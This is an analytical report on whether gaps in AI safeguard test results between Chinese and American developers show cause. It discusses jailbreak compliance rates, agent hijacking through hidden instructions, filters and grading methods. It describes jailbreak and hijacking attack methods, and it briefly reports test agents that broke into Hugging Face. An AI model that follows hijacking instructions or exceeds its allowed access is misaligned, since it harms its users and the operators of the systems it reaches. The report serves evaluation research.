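# What comparisons of AI safeguards across developers and countries show about cause

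## What the tests measure and what it takes to infer a cause

AI developers try to stop their models from helping with hacking, fraud, weapons and other harm. Outside testers check how well this works by sending the models harmful requests and counting how many they answer. The results differ greatly between developers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. The figures come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards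 and Technology (NIST).

A gap like this doesn't show that a developer's nationality causes weak safeguards, though some policy writers read it as a fact about China. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, used CAISI's results to argue that "Chinese model safeguards are consistently weak". That may be roughly fair as a description of the models CAISI tested, but DeepSeek differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than nationality. It also lets anyone download its models, and it may have spent less on safety or promised less.

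### What a test records

In this report, safeguards are everything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers (small programs that flag dangerous text) and account monitoring that a provider runs around a model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing developer, makes the same distinction.

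The difference matters because of how developers release their models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that hold what it has learned. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed one. The system-level safeguards disappear when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine and adds none, but the trained-in refusals remain in the weights until a user removes them. Whoever hosts the model can also add filters again. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, says that with open weights "those safeguards are gone," which is a little too strong for these reasons.

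A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with or without a jailbreak. Some testers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result. They use it for jailbreaks and for agent hijacking, where hidden instructions in an email or document make an AI agent act against the task its user gave it.

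These numbers depend on how each test was designed and scored. For its cyber test of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, tried 30 public jailbreaks, and reported each model's result under the jailbreak that worked best on it. Other AI models graded the responses, and the headline rate counts only those they marked "fully compliant". A jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful, so CAISI also counted the relevant keywords in each response. On GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to lower that count. CAISI's biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts as a failure of the safeguards.

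A compliance rate describes one model, in one configuration, under one set of prompts and attacks. For open-weight models, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse, because a user who removes the model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Four candidate explanations

If regulation explains the gap, compliance rates should follow the law that binds each developer. Companies under the same rules should behave alike, at least on the kinds of request the rules cover, and rates should change when a rule arrives or becomes likely. Something like this may have happened in China in late 2026. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported that November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released models with reduced offensive hacking ability after the commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of certain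 attacks. But American companies had also been restricting their most cyber-capable systems for months, so part of the change might have come without the proposal. Difference-in-differences is a design for this problem, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in the exposed one. A model that lacks the skill to write an attack is also different from one that has the skill and refuses.

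Developers' own commitments are promises that no law compels, such as a published policy of testing for dangerous abilities before release. If these promises cause stronger safeguards, then among companies in the same country and under the same laws, the models of those that promised more should comply less often with harmful requests. A company's models should also improve after it makes a promise and not before. But companies that already care about misuse are probably readier to make promises about it, so a promise may be a good sign of strong safeguards without having caused them.

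Another possible cause is money, since refusal training, filters and adversarial testing all take staff and computing power. If resources explain the gap, poor American developers should do badly too, and a developer's safeguards should improve as it grows. In early 2025 the networking company Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. SecurityWeek reported that the attack succeeded every time on DeepSeek's model and 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1. Cisco offered a version of the money explanation, suggesting that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), might have weakened its safety mechanisms. This was a conjecture, because Cisco had no more expensively trained version of the model to compare. The rates for the remaining models ran from 36% to 96%, so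 DeepSeek's result was less of an outlier than it might seem from the 100% alone.

It is also unclear what to count as resources. Z.ai is a small company by revenue but a very large one by market value. CAISI put its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion.

Release strategy is the remaining possible explanation. If the decision to publish weights explains the gap, American open-weight models should also comply often, closed Chinese models should comply less than open Chinese ones, and a single model should comply less on a filtered service than on a private machine. This could happen in two ways. A self-hosted model has no system-level safeguards unless someone adds them, which affects the score directly. A developer that expects users to strip out refusals may also see little point in training them in, which would weaken the model-level safeguards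 too. Testing the same model on a filtered service and then on its bare weights can reveal the effect of the missing filters, but not what the developer would have trained into a model it meant to keep closed.

These causes also affect one another. Chinese developers have reasons for publishing weights that don't apply to American ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes open release as a strategy that has worked under US export controls, because it lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence, and adds that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source. If that is right, a developer's country affects its safeguards partly through its release strategy. Comparing only open models would then remove some of the country's influence along with the confounding. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question. A regulator who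 wants to know what a rule against open weights would do needs the effect of release by itself, while someone asking why models from China comply more often would want to include the country's influence on release.

### Counterfactuals and confounders

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is called the counterfactual. *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook (Hernán and Robins, 2020), begins with an imaginary patient named Zeus who receives a new heart and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the operation, the operation killed him. Causal inference is difficult because nobody observes the counterfactual. DeepSeek published the weights of R1-0528, the model with the 94% rate. The counterfactual for release strategy is the rate the same model would have had if DeepSeek had planned from the start to keep it closed.

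"What if DeepSeek had been American?" is a much less clear question. Hernán and Robins discuss a similar problem with the effect of obesity on heart attacks. In their example, a man called Zeus might gain 20 kilograms by exercising less or by eating more, and have a heart attack in one case but not the other, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value. Being Chinese is similarly vague. An American DeepSeek could mean the same staff and budget under American law, or a company with American investors, or one with no export controls to work around. Each is a different change and could have a different effect. This is a good reason to ask about law, promises, money and release separately, and to distrust any single number for "the effect of country".

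Researchers can't observe counterfactuals, so they compare groups, and those comparisons can mislead. The same authors invent a family of 20 in which 13 members have heart transplants and 7 of them die, while 3 of the 7 members without transplants die. The death rates are 54% and 43%, so transplants look dangerous. But in this example, exactly 10 of the 20 would have died if everyone had had the operation, and 10 if nobody had, so the transplant has no effect on the average death rate. A difference like this could arise if the people who received transplants had been sicker to begin with. Sickness would then be a confounder, a factor that affects the result and also differs between the groups compared.

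Random assignment deals with confounders by making the groups alike apart from chance. Researchers can't randomly assign developers to work under Chinese law or to publish their weights, so they have to rely on quasi-experiments, which infer cause from differences that arose without random assignment. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), a paper on incidents in automated systems, lists risk appetite, organisation size and regulatory scrutiny as likely confounders in such studies. Nearly the same confounders apply to safeguards. The paper proposes using legal differences, such as rules that apply only above a threshold or that reach some jurisdictions earlier than others.

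Researchers usually address confounding by comparing similar cases, for example only developers of similar size. This helps with the confounders they have thought of and measured. But Hernán and Robins point out that no test on the data can confirm that nothing important is missing, however many factors the researcher includes. In this field, outsiders seldom see some of the likely confounders, such as how much a developer spends on refusal training.

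### Overlap, with an invented example

Comparing like with like also requires that the right cases exist. If surgeons gave a new heart to every patient in critical condition, there would be no untreated critical patients, and the records could not show what the operation does for such people. Hernán and Robins call this requirement positivity, and Neal's *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2020) uses the heading "Positivity/Overlap". Here, overlap means that each cause under study appears both with and without the others. Unlike the absence of hidden confounders, overlap can often be checked by looking for empty cells in a table.

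The following table shows invented compliance rates for four kinds of model, assuming that the developers differ only in country and release method.

| Invented compliance rates | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | 10% | 60% |
| Chinese | 40% | 90% |

With all four cells, we can separate release from country. Going from closed to open adds 50 points among both American models (10 to 60) and Chinese models (40 to 90). Going from American to Chinese adds 30 points among both closed and open models. Release therefore accounts for 50 points of the 80-point gap between closed American and open Chinese models, and country accounts for the other 30.

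Now suppose the testers had only closed American models, at 10%, and open Chinese models, at 90%. They would know that release and country together account for 80 points, but not how much each contributes. Release could account for 50 points and country for 30, or either one could account for all 80. It is also possible that neither factor has any effect alone and the whole gap appears only when a model is both Chinese and open. A larger sample from the same two groups would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how to divide it.

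One extra cell helps a good deal. Suppose the testers add open American models, at 60%. They can then attribute 50 points to release among American developers and 30 points to country among open models. But to predict what a closed Chinese model would do, they must assume that release has the same effect in both countries, and they can't test that assumption without data on closed Chinese models.

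The real market is close to the two-cell case. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall wrote in September 2026 that leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed, while Chinese developers have embraced openness. He cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, were both Chinese and open-weight. The other two cells also contain some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, is American and open-weight, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without its weights. But results from a cell with only one or two developers reflect those developers as much as the category.

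Separating the effects of four causes is harder than separating the effects of two. Four causes, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations, more than three times the number of developers in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Why thousands of prompts do not replace developers

Adding prompts to a test makes the results for each model more precise because it reduces some kinds of luck, such as which requests the tester chose and how the model happened to answer on a given run. But a claim about Chinese and American developers in general depends on the sample of developers, which more prompts don't enlarge.

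An invented calculation shows how little the prompts contribute. Take three Chinese developers and four American ones, with one model each. Suppose that true compliance rates within a country typically vary by 20 points (one standard deviation) from developer to developer, and that each model answers about half of *n* independent prompts. The standard error of the difference between the two country averages, in percentage points, is then

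√[(1/3 + 1/4) × (20² + 2,500/*n*)].

With 30 prompts per model, the uncertainty is 16.8 points. Using a hundred times as many prompts, 3,000 per model, lowers it by about a tenth, to 15.3, and adding more would not lower it noticeably further. Testing four times as many developers, twelve Chinese and sixteen American, with the original 30 prompts each would halve it to 8.4.

A permutation test supports the same point without any assumption about how much developers vary. Suppose all three Chinese developers score worse than all four American ones. If country had nothing to do with the scores, any three of the seven developers would be equally likely to be the Chinese ones. There are 35 ways to choose three developers from seven, and only one picks out the three worst, so the chance of this result is 1 in 35, or about 2.9%. If the reverse result would have been equally notable, the probability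 doubles to 5.7%. This is already the most extreme ordering possible, so adding prompts cannot produce stronger evidence on this test.

CAISI's comparisons involve fewer developers than that. The 2025 evaluation covered three Chinese models, all from DeepSeek, and four American models from two companies. Models from one company share staff, data and methods, so it makes sense to count companies rather than models. Even if DeepSeek did worse than both American companies, the chance of that under random labels is 1 in 3. In the biology test of July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models did, and that the other Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, answered more often still. With three Chinese developers and two American ones, the chance of such a split is 1 in 10. Although the gaps are wide, probabilities this high leave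 doubt about how far one can generalise from these models to a country's developers. They don't cast doubt on the measured behaviour of the models themselves.

Even 1 in 35 would establish only an association, because the test doesn't take into account what the label means. If the three Chinese developers in the example all publish their weights and the four American ones do not, then "open-weight" picks out the same three companies as "Chinese", and the calculation gives 1 in 35 for release strategy too. It would give the same result for "has made no safety commitments" or "earns less than a billion dollars a year" if either label divided the seven companies the same way.

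## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models against American models

CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Much of this work was on capability, meaning how well a model can code, reason or hack. The evidence on safeguards comes mainly from three assessments, of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

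In the first assessment, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The compliance rates of 94% and 8% come from this comparison. The 94% is for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, so the choice of model didn't exaggerate the gap. NIST names a later release, V3.1, as DeepSeek's best performer. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek's safeguards got weaker between the two releases while its models became more capable. The 8% for American models combines results from the open-weight gpt-oss and three closed models.

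In a press account, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests with public jailbreaks, against 5 to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, perhaps because Ticong's ranges cover several models or kinds of request, while NIST's figure is for one model under one technique. Neither Ticong nor NIST's summary gives the number of requests behind the rates.

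For a gap of ten points, a missing sample size would be a serious problem. Here it matters little. Suppose the testers had used only 25 requests for each group. The standard error of the 86-point difference would then be

√[(0.94 × 0.06 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 25],

or about 7 points, if each request counts as independent evidence. The gap would be 12 times its standard error.

CAISI also tested whether agents could be hijacked into following malicious instructions. In the 2025 comparison, agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models, according to NIST. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials in a simulated environment. CAISI had earlier worked on its method by testing an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers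 at ETH Zurich that puts agents in simulated settings such as an office workspace or a bank.

This ratio is less stable than the compliance rates because its denominator is small. If DeepSeek's agents had followed 36 of 100 malicious instructions and the American agents 3, the ratio would be 12, and one more American failure would lower it to 9. Absolute rates are easier to interpret, and some appear in two second-hand accounts of CAISI's full report. Ticong writes that agents using R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none, so no ratio can be calculated. DeepSeek's models did worse on all these measures, but the "12 times"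 could easily have been 8 or 20 with a slightly different set of attacks.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI's next two reports contain no jailbreak or hijacking tests. The December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking gives results on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and measures political censorship and downloads. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost.

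CAISI tested safeguards again in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. It compared the model with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The results vary so much by type of test that a single score would be misleading.

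CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. CAISI reported only the best of many jailbreaks, which tends to overstate compliance because the top score is partly luck. If each of 30 jailbreaks really got a model to answer 10% of requests, and the results were independent, the best one would typically score about 23% on a set of 30 requests. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and scoring it on another. CAISI describes that precaution for its hijacking tests but not for this one. Any such error would have raised GLM-5.2's compliance rate, so its low rate is fairly good evidence that the refusals were real.

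Exploit development gave the opposite result. CAISI took ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. A model can send up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI counted how many it completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The sample is small, though, and a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still go ten in a row without refusing about 5% of the time. All ten tasks also involve the same piece of software.

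SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got results similar to the government testers'. It gave GLM-5.2 a range of offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when a request isn't framed as openly malicious. The model seems to respond more to stated intent than to the task itself. Whether this is a fault depends partly on who is asking, because security staff also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and a purely technical request contains little to distinguish them from criminals. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that in July 2026, AI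 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to patch its security.

A company with a closed model can treat different users differently. Anthropic, for example, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work, as Ding and Anderson report. A developer that publishes weights has to choose one level of refusal for everybody. With strict refusals, it would lose all its legitimate security users but stop only the attackers who can't remove the refusals. This gives open-weight developers in any country a reason to train their models to refuse fewer cyber requests, but CAISI's tests don't show that Z.ai reasoned this way.

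In biology, where GLM-5.2 came between the American models and the other Chinese ones, CAISI found the gap with the American models both with and without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2's answers also contained more of the relevant detail, and jailbreaks often reduced that detail. So most of the difference probably lies in which questions GLM-5.2 will answer without a jailbreak. Part of it may come from filters, since the American models ran with their providers' safeguards on and the Chinese models had none added.

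GLM-5.2's best results were against hijacking. The testers ran each model as an agent in a simulated workspace and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, they used one set of scenarios to find the strongest of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

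Public attacks are a weak test, however, because developers can prepare for them. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 known attacks but may still be vulnerable to others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

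CAISI also ran a harder test, in which an automated system searches for new attacks against each model. It reports that GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is probably more realistic than the one from public attacks, but it is based on one malicious task hidden in one kind of material, with five runs per model. Z.ai had published no hijacking or safeguard results for comparison.

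### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Six days after the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was then available only as a hosted model, with open weights due within days. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The tests included the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of the ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, so its failure to refuse had some practical importance.

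The two institutes called these results preliminary and gave no refusal rate. They tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The assessment therefore does not compare Chinese and American safeguards. The charts that show American and Chinese models side by side compare their capabilities.

In September 2026 CAISI assessed the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. It called the model the most capable open-weight system for cybersecurity tasks to date, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Two private companies published results on the model's safeguards. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*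 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks. Its staff may well know which attacks Claude already resists, so the zero for Claude deserves more caution than the figures for GLM-5.3.

The 64% to 100% range also looks much worse than CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests even under jailbreaks. The two teams used different requests and attacks, so we can't tell from these results whether Z.ai loosened its safeguards between June and August. The consistent finding from one model to the next is that they didn't refuse offensive cyber tasks.

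### Differences among the Chinese developers

Across the series, Chinese models did worse than American ones on most safeguard measures that allow a comparison. DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks and hijacking in 2025, and all three Chinese developers' models answered sensitive biology questions more often in 2026. But the Chinese models also differed from one another, which helps in working out causes.

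GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 all come from Chinese companies and have public weights, and CAISI ran all three on its own servers without adding filters. Nationality, release method and hosting therefore cannot by themselves explain why GLM-5.2 answered fewer biology questions or resisted hijacking longer. Something that varies between companies or models must have contributed. It could be how much effort Z.ai put into refusal training, how much money it had, or the model's general ability, since CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

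A developer's country could still affect its safeguards. Chinese law or commercial pressure could lower the average for all Chinese developers and still leave wide differences between them. But those differences make the Just Security article's phrase "consistently weak" hard to defend. The phrase fits exploit development, where testers reported no resistance from either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but not GLM-5.2's handling of hijacking or openly malicious requests.

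Other evidence suggests that Chinese organisations can strengthen refusals. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version of DeepSeek's R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If the company's claim is even partly true, DeepSeek's high compliance rates reflect its priorities or budget more than any technical limit on what a Chinese developer can do with open weights.

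Some precautions don't show up in compliance rates. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times, and Ding and Anderson report that the company warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. Such warnings may reduce the harm a model can do without changing how often it refuses requests.

### CAISI's stake in the results

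CAISI is part of a government that openly wants American AI to lead. According to NIST, when the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates", and warned that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also notes that Lutnick had re-established the office under its present name that June. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, so the choice to test Chinese models is partly political.

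Politicians quickly used the results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

A stake like this could distort the results even if nobody fabricated data. CAISI wrote its own cyber and biology requests and keeps them private, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on the test. But this means outsiders can't check whether the requests happen to suit American models. CAISI is also the US government's main point of contact for the American AI industry, so its staff and American developers may well share a view of which requests a model should refuse. Chinese developers had less chance to learn that view.

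CAISI's published methods address some of these concerns. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI states how many cyber requests and jailbreaks it used and how it configured each model, and it notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which guards against cherry-picking. But those benchmarks measured capability, and CAISI makes no such statement about the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report.

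CAISI has also published findings that don't help the American side, which an office producing only propaganda would have had little reason to do. It reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after saying in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and it publicised a competition in which every frontier model failed at least once.

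The British involvement is some reassurance too, since the UK government has less to gain from American companies' sales. But the Kimi K3 assessment that UK AISI put its name to doesn't include refusal rates or a comparison with American safeguards, so UK AISI hasn't confirmed the size of the gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3 in October 2026, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), but that test measured the model's ability to develop attack code. SaferAI's work is a better check on the gap, because it compared refusals directly and SaferAI is not a government body.

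Critics of the American position have mostly addressed issues other than the compliance rates. Hartford, in *the demonization of deepseek*, objects that the 2025 report contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. This is a fair reply to people who claimed that it did, but a model without backdoors can still answer 94% of malicious requests. After the Hugging Face attack, Wei (2026) argued in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer. According to ChinaTalk, some Chinese coverage similarly contrasted OpenAI's runaway agents with the Chinese model that helped with the repairs. The attack raises serious questions about how American companies control their own agents, but that is a separate issue from whether a model refuses a criminal's request.

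A more direct reply would be a Chinese test of the same models with published refusal rates. China has institutions that could run one. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published a safety evaluation of coding models in November 2025. If Chinese testers wrote their own harmful requests and found a similar gap, the worry about CAISI's private requests would largely disappear.

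The objection is stronger against Lutnick's conclusions than against CAISI's measurements. Lutnick warned about foreign AI in general, but all the foreign models in the evaluation came from DeepSeek.

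## How the test set-up changes the measured gap

In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any filters. The measured gap therefore includes any effect of the American filters.

### Filters on one side only

CAISI chose this arrangement because it matches how people use the models. It is probably the right choice for estimating misuse, since a criminal who wants help from GLM-5.2 will pick the least protected version. It represents ordinary users less well, because many of them reach open-weight models through hosting companies that may add filters. It also combines the effects of training and hosting, so it can't show which developer was better at training a model to refuse.

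Suppose an American model and a Chinese model each comply with 40 of 100 harmful requests. The American developer hosts its model behind a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful answers. The filter stops 36 of the 40, so a tester reports a compliance rate of 4% for the American model and 40% for the Chinese one. Both developers did equally well at refusal training, and the whole gap of 36 points comes from the filter. A filter can also reverse a ranking. If the American model complied with 70 requests, its reported rate behind the same filter would be 7%, and it would still look much safer than the Chinese model.

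In general,

measured compliance = compliance without the filter × (1 − share of harmful answers blocked),

and a single measured rate can't reveal both numbers on the right. A 4% rate could come from a well-trained model with no filter, or from a model that complies 80% of the time behind a filter that blocks 95% of the harmful answers. Even a gap as wide as the one in CAISI's 2025 test is within reach of a good filter. A model that complied 94% of the time, as DeepSeek's did, would score 8% if a filter blocked about 91% of its harmful answers. Filters probably don't explain that whole gap, though, because the American 8% includes the open-weight gpt-oss.

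*CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of cyber tasks that can serve both attackers and defenders, provides some direct evidence of how much filters contribute to refusals. It counted a model's own refusals separately from its provider's interventions. For the closed models, provider filters and automatic switches to a fallback model made up 5,586 of 5,614 recorded refusals (99.5%), and the other 28 came from the models themselves.

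This doesn't prove that the closed models would have helped without filters, because a filter that acts first hides what the model would have done. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately, so the model had little chance to refuse. The result for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is more informative. Filters produced all of its refusals, on average after the model had used 246,873 tokens (word fragments), so it had evidently worked on these tasks for a long time without objecting. For dual-use cyber work, much of the closed models' advantage seems to come from how they are hosted.

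In the same study, all ten refusals recorded for MiMo V2.6 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from Xiaomi, came from the hosting company's content filter. A tester who ran the weights privately would have recorded none of them.

CAISI could have separated the effects of training from those of hosting. For the capability tests in the same report, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off and the trained-in refusals still active. Sending its malicious requests to those versions too would have shown how often the American models comply without their filters. CAISI's exploit-development test has a similar problem, because the score doesn't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a filter.

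CAISI tried to guard against a faulty installation of GLM-5.2. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. But those benchmarks measure capability, and compression could in principle weaken refusals without lowering the scores.

### Two verdicts on GLM-5.2

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, which seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Hosting is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI used the bare weights, the least protected configuration, and still saw refusals. The Next Web notes that Z.ai can add safeguards to its own service, so testing through that service should, if anything, have given SaferAI more refusals than CAISI.

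The difference in tasks explains more. CAISI's openly malicious requests were single messages on topics such as planning attacks, sabotage and evading defences. SaferAI was also measuring capability, and The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Capability tests usually set a technical problem without mentioning a victim. CAISI's exploit-development tasks were like this, and GLM-5.2 refused none of those either. So the two testers probably agree about how the model behaves on similar tasks.

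A third test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, fits this reading. GLM-5.2 worked seriously on open-ended hacking research, inspecting source code and building its own tools, but solved none of the problems. A low refusal rate can therefore overstate how much practical help an attacker gets.

The reported refusal rate depends on the mix of requests. If a model refuses 90% of openly malicious requests and no purely technical ones, a tester would correctly report a rate of 90% using only malicious requests, zero using only technical ones, and 45% using equal numbers of each.

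SaferAI's biology result is weaker evidence of a gap than its cyber result, because The Next Web reports a contrast only on the cyber benchmark, where Opus 4.7 refused too often to finish. If the biology tasks read like exam questions, American models might also refuse few of them, and GLM-5.2's zero refusals would not set it apart. Even in the cyber test, Opus 4.7's refusals may have come largely from Anthropic's filters, as Opus 4.8's did in *CyberDualEval*.

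### The choice of attack and the number of tries

A tester can use one jailbreak on every model or look for the best jailbreak against each. Suppose jailbreak A gets 80% compliance from a Chinese model and 10% from an American one, while jailbreak B gets 20% and 70%. The American model looks 70 points safer if the tester uses only A, but 50 points less safe if the tester uses only B. If the tester picks the best attack for each model, the rates are 80% and 70%. This last approach, which CAISI took with its 30 public jailbreaks, is closest to what a determined attacker would find.

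The number of tries matters as well. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for the simplest case. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. As the number of attempts increases, the gap between two models' success rates can therefore grow and then shrink, even though neither model changes.

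| Attempts per request | Model with a 1% chance per attempt | Model with a 10% chance per attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 70 points |
| 200 | 87% | 100% | 13 points |

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the test set-up had large effects in practice. They tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack led another by 32 points, but fell 50 points behind it when they changed the number of responses allowed and the way one of the attacks searched for prompts. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the number of responses mattered by itself. In another experiment, they sent each request to a model 100 times without any jailbreak. By one method of grading, the model gave a harmful answer at least once to half of the requests.

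### What the grader counts

The rate in that last experiment was 100% under a cruder grading method, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. The other method uses an AI model to judge whether the response is specific and convincing. For one kind of attack, Nguyen and colleagues got 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) with the phrase list and 4 (2.7%) with the AI grader. With a trained classifier, the rate was 62.7%. When they read the final responses from one model, 31 of 50 merely restated the request.

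Neither grader was always stricter. Another attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the AI grader. The researchers had no human verdicts to compare with, so they couldn't say which grader was more accurate overall. But the phrase list was clearly wrong about the restated requests.

Does grader error make the gap between American and Chinese models look bigger than it is? If the grader is equally unreliable for both groups, it does the opposite. Suppose it flags a share *s* of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other responses. Then

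measured gap = (*s* − *f*) × true gap.

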